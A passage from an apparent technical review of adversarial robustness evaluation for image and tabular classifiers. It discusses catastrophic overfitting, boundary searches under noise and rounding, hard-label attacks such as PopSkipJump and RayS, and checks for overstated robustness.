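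FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can contain information about that label, which makes a shortcut possible. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the failure to a backdoor, where a network has learned to associate a hidden pattern with a class. They argue that the perturbations of failed networks contain such a pattern for each class. These networks classified FGSM versions of training images at least as accurately as the originals.

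This could explain the shape of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's curve. A short step might damage the image's ordinary features without adding enough of the pattern to identify the class, and a full step might add enough to restore the correct label. Zhao and colleagues did not test intermediate step lengths in this way, so the connection is a hypothesis. Retraining the failed networks on unmodified images helped only temporarily. Their other remedy penalises weights that are far from their layer's average.

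*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after catastrophic overfitting, the network had almost completely stopped using features shared by several classes, which it had used earlier in training. This is consistent with the network replacing more general features with a shortcut, but does not show which change came first.

### Does the second boundary cause the failure?

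Kim and colleagues suggest that distortion might cause catastrophic overfitting. In their run, the two appeared, disappeared and returned together, and their remedy removed both. But a common cause could produce the same timing. The remedy also changes which examples the network trains on, so its success doesn't show that the second boundary caused the overfitting.

In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch results, by contrast, PGD accuracy had already reached zero by the time the new boundary appeared in the average curves. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A few early re-entries would raise Kim and colleagues' count but might not be visible in average accuracies at three lengths. Kim and colleagues also used a random start in training, whereas Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used plain FGSM for this experiment. To settle which came first, someone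 would need to count re-entries on individual rays throughout the collapse, with the same training method.

Pan's measurements suggest that the training attack's direction deteriorates before PGD accuracy collapses. Before the collapse, the cosine between that direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. After the collapse, accuracy was still 86% under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255, even though it had collapsed under ten-step PGD. This resembles the middle stage of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, when moving along the FGSM direction had little effect at any tested length.

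The clearest evidence of a cause comes from *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, in which Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on these images with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which don't cause catastrophic overfitting on the original images. Patterns much weaker than the budget had little effect, and much stronger ones let the network classify the images robustly. When the pattern was about as strong as the budget, the network overfitted catastrophically. It had used both the pattern and the original image before the overfitting, but relied only on the pattern afterwards.

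Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the network learns a shortcut instead of complex robust features. Their intervention shows that easy features in the data can trigger the failure. This finding and the DeepFool result suggest that a second boundary along the FGSM ray is more likely a consequence of the failure than its general cause.

The second boundary may still help the failure persist. Once full-length FGSM points have the correct label again, training on them does little to remove the adversarial interval closer to the original input. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli use this to explain why networks rarely recover on their own. However, the network in Kim and colleagues' run did recover between epochs 45 and 72.

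## Boundaries blurred by noise, rounding and discrete inputs

Every crossing described so far, including those that single-step training creates, occurs at an exact distance. This assumes that the classifier always gives the same label to the same input, and that inputs can take any value along the ray. But some classifiers deliberately add random noise, computers round the numbers they store, and a feature such as job type takes only discrete values.

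### When the label is random

Suppose a classifier draws fresh noise for each query. A point on the ray then has no fixed label, only a probability p(t) of getting the original one. The boundary becomes the distance at which p(t) equals one half, and the single-crossing property requires p(t) to pass one half at most once. (With more than two classes, the original label can still be the most common one slightly below one half, so one can also use the point where it ties with its strongest rival.)

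Noise can move a boundary as well as blur it. The small three-ReLU network changes label at t = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to t before each query, p(t) still crosses one half three times, close to the original crossings. With a standard deviation of 1, p(t) falls steadily and crosses one half only at 1.5. The noisy classifier then has the single-crossing property even though the underlying network doesn't, and its first crossing is three times as far from t = 0.

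Ordinary bisection cannot recover from a label changed by noise. Suppose it searches from 0 to 1, the only crossing is at 0.3, and noise changes each label with probability 10%. The first test, at 0.5, should give a wrong label. If noise changes this to the original label, bisection discards everything below 0.5, including the crossing. All later tests are above 0.5, so if noise doesn't change their labels, the search converges to 0.5 instead of 0.3.

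If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all the answers in a ten-step search are correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Early errors can shift the result the most, since a single false answer at step k moves it by at most 1/2^k of the starting interval, which is half at the first step and about a thousandth at the tenth. The chance of at least one false answer in the first three steps is 27%.

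Errors in the other direction make the distance too short, which can't happen with a deterministic classifier. If a test at 0.25 gives a wrong label, even though that point usually gets the original one, bisection takes 0.25 as its new far end and finishes there.

### Bisection that allows for false answers

The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. For ten steps and a 10% error rate, this gives:

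| Queries per step | Total queries | Chance that all ten majorities are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

Repetition spends as many queries on easy steps as on hard ones. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, cite a better method by Burnashev and Zigangirov from 1974. To find one of N positions with error rate q and failure probability δ, it needs an average of at most

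(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − q)/q)) / (1 − H(q))

queries, where H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q) measures how uncertain an answer is. For 1,024 positions, a 10% error rate and a 95% chance of success, this is about 33 queries.

Such methods keep a probability distribution over the crossing's location instead of discarding half the interval. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the standard version, which starts with a probability density over the interval and queries the median. If answers are correct with probability 0.9, it multiplies the density on the side the answer indicates by 1.8 and the density on the other side by 0.2. Then it queries the new median.

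In the example with a crossing at 0.3, suppose the first answer, at 0.5, is false. The half below 0.5 is left with 10% of the total probability. The next queries are at 0.72, 0.60 and 0.53, and if all three answers are correct, the probability below 0.5 rises to 18%, then 32%, then 58%. The fifth query is therefore at 0.43, back in the correct half, which ordinary bisection would have discarded after the first answer.

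This version assumes the same error rate everywhere. But if p(t) changes gradually, answers close to the boundary are right only slightly more than half the time. Frazier and colleagues therefore repeat the query at each point until a statistical test indicates which side of the boundary the point is on, which takes longer the closer the point is to the boundary. They prove that the error in the boundary's estimated location then shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of queries. Halving this error takes roughly four times as many queries, whereas deterministic bisection needs only one more query.

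Gretta and Price avoid this problem by accepting any position where the probability is close enough to the target. In their experiments with a tolerance of 0.1, their method needed fewer queries than simple repetition with at least 1,000 positions, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion.

All these methods assume a single crossing. Frazier and colleagues require exactly one point where the correct answer changes direction, and Gretta and Price require the probabilities to be in sorted order. If the three-ReLU network gives wrong answers 10% of the time, p(t) is 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 on its four stretches. A search from 0 to 4 first queries t = 2, usually gets the original label, and is then likely to settle near 2.5. Repeating the query at 2 only increases the probability the search assigns to a boundary beyond 2.

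### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJump to random labels. They replaced its bisection with a search that fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of the original label:

p(u) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(u − z)))

Here u runs from 0 at the adversarial end of the segment to 1 at the original image, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve and ε is a background error rate. The attack starts with a uniform prior over a grid of values for z, s and ε. It then repeatedly queries the point expected to be most informative about them and updates the distribution.

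The attack next estimates the boundary's normal from random probes, as HopSkipJump does, but uses its estimates of s and ε to choose the number of probes, aiming to match HopSkipJump's accuracy without noise. If the boundary is sharp and each label is false with probability ε, the attack needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes as without noise, which is 1.23 times as many when ε is 5% and 1.56 times when it is 10%. The attack stops searching for the boundary when further searching would take more queries than it would save in probes.

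The probes also have to reach farther, because HopSkipJump's stay so close to the boundary that, if p(t) changes gradually, nearly all of them return either label with about equal probability. On MNIST, PopSkipJump's probes travel about 220 times as far, which is 28% of the distance D from the original image to the point where the search started. Along any one direction they typically move about 1% of D, so a second sheet of the boundary at that distance could bias the estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the larger radius made no significant difference on deterministic networks.

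The attacks were tested on 500 MNIST images against a network whose label was randomly replaced in 0%, 5% or 10% of queries. The table shows each attack's median number of queries and how much its median distance to the boundary grew from its noise-free result.

| Attack | Growth at 5% | Growth at 10% | Queries at 0% | Queries at 5% | Queries at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 times | 6.0 times | 12,844 | 13,333 | 13,108 |
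| HopSkipJump, majority of 3 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 38,532 | 42,009 | 40,813 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 14,270 | 17,856 | 17,931 |

With HopSkipJump's usual stopping rule, a bisection on MNIST takes 15 queries. At a 5% noise level, only 46% of searches have none of their 15 labels replaced, although replacing one wrong label with another does no harm. PopSkipJump needed only about 25% more queries at either noise level. With stronger noise it needs many more, possibly a million.

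Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested random cropping, Gaussian noise on the input and dropout, which switches off random units. After 32 iterations, PopSkipJump's distances were about as short as HopSkipJump's on the same network without noise. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against hard-label attacks, beyond making them use more queries. They measured each distance along the direction the attack returned, using the network's true probabilities to find the boundary. The results therefore show that PopSkipJump finds good directions, but its final point may lie slightly on the original side of the boundary.

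The S-shaped curve is monotone, so PopSkipJump needs the probability to be monotone along the stretch it searches. That stretch is 1.5 times the distance to the latest point, because the fit works better with queries on both sides of the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plot S-shaped probability curves for one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image at several iterations. They saw similar curves for almost all the images they checked, but they do not report how many they checked or how many were exceptions. This is some evidence that the segments hard-label attacks search often cross the boundary only once.

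### Noise only where the network is unsure

Random noise also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Zimmer and colleagues therefore add it only when the network's confidence, its highest class probability, is below a threshold. Ordinary images rarely trigger the defence, since 90% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had a confidence above 90%. An attack that searches for the boundary can't avoid triggering it, because confidence at the boundary is at most one half.

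They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against PopSkipJump, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 20,000 queries per image. They measured robust accuracy on 100 images that the undefended network classified correctly.

| Noise level | Noise is on | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | never | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | always | 94% | 53% |
| 0.02 | below 0.97 confidence | 94% | 62% |
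| 0.05 | always | 82% | 71% |
| 0.05 | below 0.97 confidence | 87% | 64% |
| 0.05 | below 0.8 confidence | 94% | 59% |

The gain from 53% to 62% is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with only 100 images, and because Zimmer and colleagues chose the best of many combinations of noise level and threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, where the defence should hardly ever act, robust accuracy still varied between 42% and 49% across noise levels. The gain in unmodified accuracy at a noise level of 0.05 is much more reliable because they measured it on the full test set.

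They also tried JPEG compression as the defence against SurFree. At one quality setting, compressing only images with confidence below 0.97 raised robust accuracy from 73% to 83%, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed at 92%. But across confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 1, robust accuracy at this setting varied between 36% and 83% with no clear pattern. JPEG compression is deterministic but rounds parts of the image, so small changes in the input can make the scores jump. These jumps may have stopped some attacks largely by accident.

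On ImageNet, PopSkipJump failed on 97% of the images even without a defence, and the defence raised that figure by at most one percentage point. Stronger noise reduced robust accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to noise flipping labels in the attacker's favour.

The defence hides the boundary, but wherever the undefended network gives a wrong label with confidence above the threshold, the defended one always gives the same wrong label. An attacker who finds such a point another way, such as by using gradients from a similar network, doesn't need to locate the boundary. Zimmer and colleagues compared their defence with adversarial training, which changes the network itself. At 91% accuracy on unmodified images, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 83% against PopSkipJump, while their defence with random cropping had 43%.

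### Rounding to 256 levels

An attack usually treats pixel values as real numbers between 0 and 1, but most image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 apart. Saving the image changes each value by at most half that gap, or about 0.002. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over that range, they typically move the image by about 0.0011 along any given direction, however many pixels the image has.

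This is small, but attacks locate boundaries much more precisely. If HopSkipJump starts at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from a 224 × 224 colour image, its bisection stops within 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ of a crossing. Rounding can easily move the result back to the original side of the boundary.

Rounding can also erase a very small perturbation. CGBA's final median perturbation on ImageNet is 0.59. Spread over 150,528 colour values, that is a typical change of about 0.0015 each, which is less than half a level, so many of these changes would disappear when the attacker saved the image.

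Rounding can make even an affine classifier's label change more than once along a direction. Suppose that raising two pixels by a and b brightness levels gives a margin of 0.6 − 2a + 1.5b. Along the direction (1, 0.9), the unrounded margin reaches zero once, at t = 0.92. With rounding, the first pixel rises by one level at t = 0.5, and the margin drops to −1.4. The second pixel rises by one level at t = 0.56, which brings the margin back to 0.1 and restores the original label. The label changes for good at t = 1.5, when the first pixel rises again.

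The adversarial interval from 0.5 to 0.56 is about 0.0002 wide on the scale from 0 to 1, and all three crossings lie within 0.6 levels of the crossing without rounding. Rounding can affect a longer stretch if the ray runs almost parallel to the boundary, but otherwise it can't explain an interval many levels wide.

### Sums that depend on their order

Rounding inside the computer can change a label even when the input stays the same. Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can give a different result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies from run to run.

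Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured this effect on a linear classifier with 1,000 input coordinates. They chose points on the boundary, where the output should be 0. When they reordered the sum by hand in double precision, the output varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. In 1,000 ordinary runs on one processor, it varied by about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. Points farther from the boundary than these amounts always kept their label.

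These variations are surprisingly large for double precision. For coordinates of typical size 1, the usual worst-case bound for such a sum is around 10⁻¹³, so the inputs may have been much larger or part of the calculation less precise. A brightness level is still more than a million times as wide as the measured variation.

The variation is larger at lower precision, and most networks run in single precision or below. Single precision also limits bisection directly, because neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. In HopSkipJump's 26-step bisection from a distance of 10, roughly the last seven steps change a typical colour value by less than that, so many bright pixels do not change.

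Shanmugavelu and colleagues also studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They trained 100 copies of a ten-layer network on a dataset of linked research papers and tested each copy on 500 papers. Without an attack, the networks classified an average of 405 papers correctly, whether or not the order of addition could vary between runs.

An attacker can try to influence the order by running another program on the same processor. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications for this purpose and searched for the matrix size that most often changed the label. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. On inputs that an adversarial perturbation had already moved towards the boundary, the attack reduced the average number of correctly classified papers from 316 to 303. They report a drop in accuracy of up to 4.6% for this case, but 13 papers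 out of 500 is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the 316. Using gradients to search for the worst order, assuming that any order is possible, lowered the average to 298.

### Scores that jump

Some models' scores jump even when computed exactly. A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. When one value overtakes another, the output can change abruptly.

Suppose a layer has three units with values 1, t and 2t − 2 along a ray, and it keeps only the largest value and sets the others to zero. The margin is the first unit's output minus the second's plus the third's. Up to t = 1, the first value is largest and the margin is 1. Between 1 and 2, the second is largest and the margin is −t. Beyond 2, the third is largest and the margin is 2t − 2, so the original label returns. The margin jumps from 1 to −1 at t = 1 and from −2 to 2 at t = 2, without passing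 through zero either time.

At a boundary of this kind, the margin jumps across zero without the two scores tying, so no bound on its slope can rule out a crossing between two test points. Bisection still works on a stretch with one crossing, because it uses only labels. Gradients are much less useful because, in this example, the margin's slope is zero before t = 1 and doesn't indicate that a jump is coming.

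Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed k-winners-take-all as a defence, partly because it makes gradients unreliable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke it in 2020 by estimating the gradient from many points around the input, which averages over the jumps in the network's output. The earlier failure of gradient attacks was therefore poor evidence of robustness.

Decision trees have jumps too, but an evaluator who has the tree can list them all. Each split compares one feature with a threshold. Along a ray, feature j reaches its threshold at most once, at the distance

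t = (threshold − x_j) / d_j

A ray crosses each split's threshold at most once, so a tree with N splits has at most N label changes along the ray. Testing one point in each interval between crossings finds them all. Two splits are enough for the label to change and then change back. Suppose features a and b both equal t, the position along the ray, and the tree gives a wrong label only if a is above 1 and b is at most 2. The label is then wrong between t = 1 and t = 2 and original everywhere else.

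### Paths with no valid inputs

With categorical features, a ray may leave the set of valid inputs immediately. Suppose a credit model represents "employed" as (1, 0) and "self-employed" as (0, 1). The model will still return a label for (0.6, 0.4), so bisection can find a crossing between the two job types to any precision. But only the two ends of that segment represent job types an applicant can have.

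Another option is to number the categories and move through them in order, but then the number of times the label changes depends on the order chosen. Suppose a model gives the original label to tenants, a wrong label to homeowners and the original label to people who live with their parents. In that order, the label changes twice. If homeowners come last, the same model's label changes only once.

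The tabular attack by Kazoom and colleagues orders categories by their SHAP contributions. It favours substitutions between categories with similar values, and during refinement it rounds each change to the nearest allowed category. Kazoom and colleagues note that HopSkipJump would also need careful changes to keep categorical features valid.

However, their ordering uses the absolute size of the contribution, so a category that raises the original class's score by 0.3 sits next to one that lowers it by 0.3. Suppose three categories contribute −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 to the margin, and everything else contributes 0. Sorting them by absolute size gives the labels wrong, original and wrong, so bisection can miss a change. Sorting them by signed value, from −0.3 to 0.2, gives wrong, wrong and original, which has only one change, so bisection is safe.

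An attacker can test every value of a single categorical feature. Testing combinations is harder, because ten features with five values each give almost ten million possible inputs. The smallest perturbation is still well defined as the fewest features an attacker must change to get a wrong label, but searching along a straight line through the encoded values may not find it.

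## Effects on measured robustness and how to check for them

A verified adversarial point gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so missing a closer label change can make a deterministic classifier look more robust than it is, but not less robust. To verify the point, the evaluator has to check the label at the reported distance and on the image as saved.

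### Missed crossings and poor directions

Let r be the distance an attack reports for an input, G the shortest first-crossing distance among all the directions it tried, and ρ the smallest adversarial perturbation in any direction. The reported point lies on one of the tried directions, so r ≥ G ≥ ρ, and the total error splits into two parts:

r − ρ = (r − G) + (G − ρ)

For an attack that keeps its best result, the first part comes mainly from missed crossings, including those that made the attack reject a good direction. The second part comes from the attack never trying a better direction. Neither part can be negative, so they can't cancel each other out.

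Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 inputs that the network classifies correctly. For 400 of them, the label first changes within the perturbation budget along at least one of the directions tried, but for 40 of these the search reports a distance beyond the budget. The evaluator counts those 40 as robust along with the other 600 and reports a robust accuracy of 64%, although finding the first label change along the same directions would give 60%.

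The 4-point error is the share of inputs that are vulnerable, 40%, times the share of those that the search missed, 10%. At the same miss rate, the error would be 9 points for a network with 90% vulnerable inputs and 1 point for one with 10%. The error can therefore change how networks rank. A second network with a robust accuracy of 62% and no re-entries would rank below the first despite being more robust.

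Missing the first label change affects robust accuracy only if the true distance is within the budget and the reported distance is beyond it. With a budget of 8/255, an attack that reports 6/255 instead of 2/255 still counts as a success, and one that reports 20/255 instead of 10/255 still counts as a failure. Both errors increase the average reported distance, however.

Now suppose another 100 inputs have adversarial points within the budget, but only in directions the attack never tried. The true robust accuracy is then 50%, so the measured figure is 14 points too high. Missed crossings account for 4 of those points, and untried directions account for the other 10, which rescanning the tried directions cannot correct.

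Errors from poor directions can be much larger than that. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on a network trained with Adversarial Interpolation. The network's robust accuracy was 71.40% when the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss and 37.54% when it used a different loss that targeted nine wrong classes in turn. APGD doesn't bisect a ray, so missed crossings in a bisection can't explain the 34-point gap. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) reports adversarial perturbations in the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms that were up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller than those from rival attacks.

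### RayS as a test for overstated robustness

Chen and Gu used RayS to look for networks whose reported robustness was too high. Besides robust accuracy, they measured the average decision boundary distance (ADBD), defined as the average ℓ∞ distance from all test examples to their nearest decision boundaries. They estimated it by averaging the shortest distances the attack found, so the measured ADBD is an upper bound on the true value.

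The ADBD differs from the average perturbation size of successful attacks, which can't exceed the budget. For the fixed-budget attacks in the tests, that average was always very close to the budget of 0.031 and gave little information about the network. The ADBD also includes inputs whose nearest known adversarial point lies beyond the budget.

They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 random test images, with up to 40,000 queries per image. Two networks were trained with well-established methods, PGD adversarial training and TRADES, and the other three with newer methods that had the best claimed robust accuracy at the time. The last column gives Croce and Hein's results for the same five methods with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

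| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | RayS | ADBD from RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% | 0.038 | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% | 0.040 | 53.08% |
| SENSE | 60.1% | 42.5% | 0.029 | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 0.030 | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 0.031 | 36.45% |

Adversarial Interpolation scored well above the other methods under PGD but below both established methods under RayS. Under RayS, all three newer networks had boundaries about a quarter closer than the TRADES network's. The three newer networks were also the least robust of the five under AutoAttack.

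This result holds even though RayS relies on the unchanged-label inference. Each success is an adversarial point within the budget, and any crossings that RayS missed made the three networks look more robust than they are.

The AutoAttack figures are 4 to 10 points lower than those from RayS, so RayS still overstated robustness. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because Croce and Hein used the whole test set and accuracy on unmodified images differs by up to 1.3 points between the two papers. That difference may reflect the choice of images or different trained copies of the networks. AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. On another network, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports robust accuracy of 32.02% with a different ensemble, against 32.06% with AutoAttack.

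An average distance is sensitive to a few large errors. Suppose the correct average over 1,000 inputs is 0.030, but for 40 of them the search reports 0.10 instead of 0.02. The reported average is then 0.0332, which is 11% too high. An evaluator who sees only the average can't tell whether a few distances are badly wrong or the whole network is slightly more robust.

### What a budget curve can reveal

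If misclassified inputs count as having distance zero, the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget equals the average distance. Each input with a missed crossing makes the curve too high between G and r, so the error can be zero at a single reported budget and large at others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found that which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the budget.

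Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) use this area to rank attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. They took the smallest distance any implementation found for each input, then compared each attack's curve with the curve from these best distances. No attack matched the best curve exactly, so each missed some of the smallest perturbations. The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't rank RayS or other hard-label attacks.

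Whether a budget curve can reveal re-entry depends on how the evaluator computes it. One method finds the smallest adversarial distance for each input and counts how many of these distances exceed each budget. That count can never rise as the budget grows, whatever the network does. The other method reruns the attack at each budget and checks the final point. Accuracy can then rise at a larger budget, and a rise shows that the attack is missing adversarial points it could have found.

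If FGSM succeeds on an input at 4/255 and fails at 8/255, the original label has returned between those two budgets. With PGD, the same pattern could also come from a poor step size or a local minimum, because PGD may follow different paths at the two budgets.

Comparing results for individual inputs helps and needs no further queries. Suppose an attack on 1,000 inputs succeeds on 300 at 4/255 and on 450 at 8/255. The success rate rises as expected, but the attack may fail at 8/255 on 50 of the inputs where it succeeded at 4/255. In that case, 500 inputs have a known adversarial point within 8/255, so robust accuracy at that budget is at most 50%, not 55%.

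Carlini and colleagues also recommended checks at very large budgets. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, because it can turn the input into an image of another class. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, any image can become solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so no classifier can have a median robustness above that. These checks detect badly broken attacks but are too coarse to detect a search that finds a boundary at 10/255 and misses one at 5/255.

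Drawing a curve for a fixed-budget attack can take a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the budget for each input. Cinà and colleagues similarly double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one of each, and then bisect, using ten runs in total. This assumes that success changes only once as the budget grows, which is another form of the single-crossing assumption.

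With FGSM, the search doubles the budget along a ray until the attack succeeds, then bisects. On the small three-ReLU network, an attack with a starting budget of 0.4 fails, but it succeeds at 0.8, and the search converges to the correct distance of 0.5. If the search starts at 2, the attack fails there and succeeds at 4, and the search converges to 2.5 because it missed the first adversarial interval. Doubling can't skip that interval if the search starts below it and the interval's far end is more than twice as far out as its near end. Cinà and colleagues start ℓ∞ searches at 1/255, which makes a skip less likely than a large starting budget would.

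Papers on new attacks now often report results at several budgets. *SDM* (2026), for example, uses budgets from 4/255 to 24/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and reports success rates 1.37 points higher than PGD's and 0.80 points higher than APGD's. These gaps are so small that a 4-point error affecting only one of the attacks would decide the ranking.

### Indicators that an attack has failed

A budget curve shows that an attack went wrong somewhere but not where. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks on the attack itself. They flag:

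- gradients that are zero or impossible to compute
- a loss that changes sharply between nearby points
- an adversarial point that the attack found and then discarded
- an attack that was still improving when it stopped
- an attack that fools a substitute model but not the real one
- an attack that fails even without a limit on the perturbation

The check for discarded points is the most relevant to re-entry. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries, including Foolbox, returned the last point on the path even if only an earlier one was adversarial. On the k-winners-take-all defence, this happened for 23% of the inputs. Fixing this and the attack's other problems reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. Discarded points can account for at most 23 of those 58 percentage points, so most of the overstatement had other causes. The check also flagged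 33% of the inputs for a defence that randomly transforms each image, but a single wrong label may be due to chance with that defence.

A PGD path can bend, so returning to the original label along it isn't quite the same as re-entry along a fixed direction. The check also examines only points that the attack visited. If a bisection queries no point inside an adversarial interval, it has none to discard, and the check misses the interval.

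The check without a perturbation limit can flag an evaluation even when the reported robust accuracy is about right. It flagged at least two of the ten inputs tested on each of six published robust networks, and Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable. For one of these networks, by Carmon and colleagues, two versions of APGD gave robust accuracies of 55% and 59% on 100 images. AutoAttack gives 59.53% for that defence on the whole test set, so its additional attacks did not reveal a large overstatement at the usual perturbation limit. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when an evaluation passes all six checks.

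### Checking a reported distance

An evaluator can test for missed crossings directly with a modest amount of computation. For instance, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 might fail on 640 of the example's 1,000 inputs, which are then counted as robust.

The evaluator should first record every point the attack queries and keep the nearest one with a wrong label. Cinà and colleagues do this without changing the attack, by wrapping the network in a program that monitors each query. This needs only one extra query to confirm the saved image's label, or several if the classifier is random.

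The evaluator then rescans the ray on which the attack found its best point, from the input up to the budget. With a step of 0.25/255, this takes 32 queries per input. Only the 640 inputs reported as robust need rescanning, because a nearer crossing can't change the result for the others. The total is 20,480 queries, about half of what Chen and Gu allowed for a single image. To correct the average distance as well, the evaluator has to scan all 1,000 inputs, each up to its reported distance.

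If the 640 scans find no adversarial point, the rate of such misses among similar inputs is probably below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to adversarial intervals wider than the scan step along the final directions. The attack may also have wrongly rejected better directions during its search. Rescanning every rejected direction could take over a million queries per image, but scanning a random sample of 100 takes 3,200.

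The scan needs fewer queries for attacks like RayS if the threat model allows only 8-bit images. Every coordinate of a RayS direction is +1 or −1, so all pixels change by the same amount. Within a budget of 8/255, the ray contains only eight 8-bit images besides the original, and eight queries test them all. This doesn't work for directions that change pixels by different amounts, or if the attacker may submit unrounded values.

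The evaluator should then repeat the scan with a smaller step. Halving the step to 0.125/255 takes 32 more queries at the new midpoints, and halving it again takes another 64. If the three scans correct 30, 8 and 2 inputs, there are probably few intervals left that are wide enough to detect. If each scan corrects as many inputs as the one before, the step is still too large.

Evenly spaced points can also line up with a regular pattern in the network, as in the scan that missed all 1,024 crossings of the tent network. Testing one random point in each step instead makes this very unlikely, but it weakens the guarantee. The scan is then sure to hit only intervals at least twice as wide as the step.

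An evaluator can test the bisection by repeating it from different far ends on the same ray. If two searches give clearly different distances, the ray has a re-entry. On the three-ReLU network, far ends of 2.8 and 3.2 would reveal the re-entry. Searching a range of 0.1 to a tolerance of 0.0001 takes ten queries, plus one to check the far end, so five far ends take 55. The evaluator can also restart the whole attack in new directions, which mainly checks whether the first directions were poor. Carlini and colleagues note that at least ten random starting points have proved effective.

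A multi-step gradient attack provides an independent comparison. For each input that resists all its attacks, AutoAttack runs 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 iterations of FAB, and 5,000 queries of Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, and Square Attack uses scores but no gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input and checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't increase the success rate.

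The individual comparisons help locate the error. If the gradient attack succeeds within the budget where the ray search failed, and a fine rescan of the searched rays finds nothing, the ray search probably chose poor directions. If the ray search succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the network may mask useful gradients, as the three newer networks in the RayS tests may have done. FGSM training leaves some networks most vulnerable at about 20% of the full step, and either a multi-step attack or a rescan would reveal this weakness.

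| Check | Extra cost per input | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the nearest adversarial point | 1 query | points the attack never queried |
| Rescan the final direction | 32 queries | intervals narrower than the step |
| Halve the step twice | 96 queries | intervals narrower than the new step |
| Rescan 100 rejected directions | 3,200 queries | crossings on the other rejected directions |
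| Bisect from five far ends | 55 queries | an interval that all five searches skip |
| Restart the attack ten times | 10 times the original attack | an error that every run repeats |
| Run AutoAttack | up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries | adversarial points that all four attacks miss |

An evaluator with the network's weights can sometimes do better, because ExactLine or a Lipschitz bound can rule out crossings between test points.

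The results should include the scan's step and range, the far end and tolerance of the bisection, the treatment of clipping, and the number of inputs whose distance fell after the rescan. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a reported distance is the first crossing or a later one. For example, Liu and colleagues define the distance that Sign-OPT minimises as the smallest that changes the label, but a footnote says that the minimisation is done by binary search, which can return a later crossing.

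### The single crossing as a working approximation

Multiple label changes along a direction may matter little in practice, because an attack succeeds if it finds any crossing within the budget, whether or not it is the first. An attack that settles on a later crossing or rejects a good direction may also correct the mistake in a later iteration.

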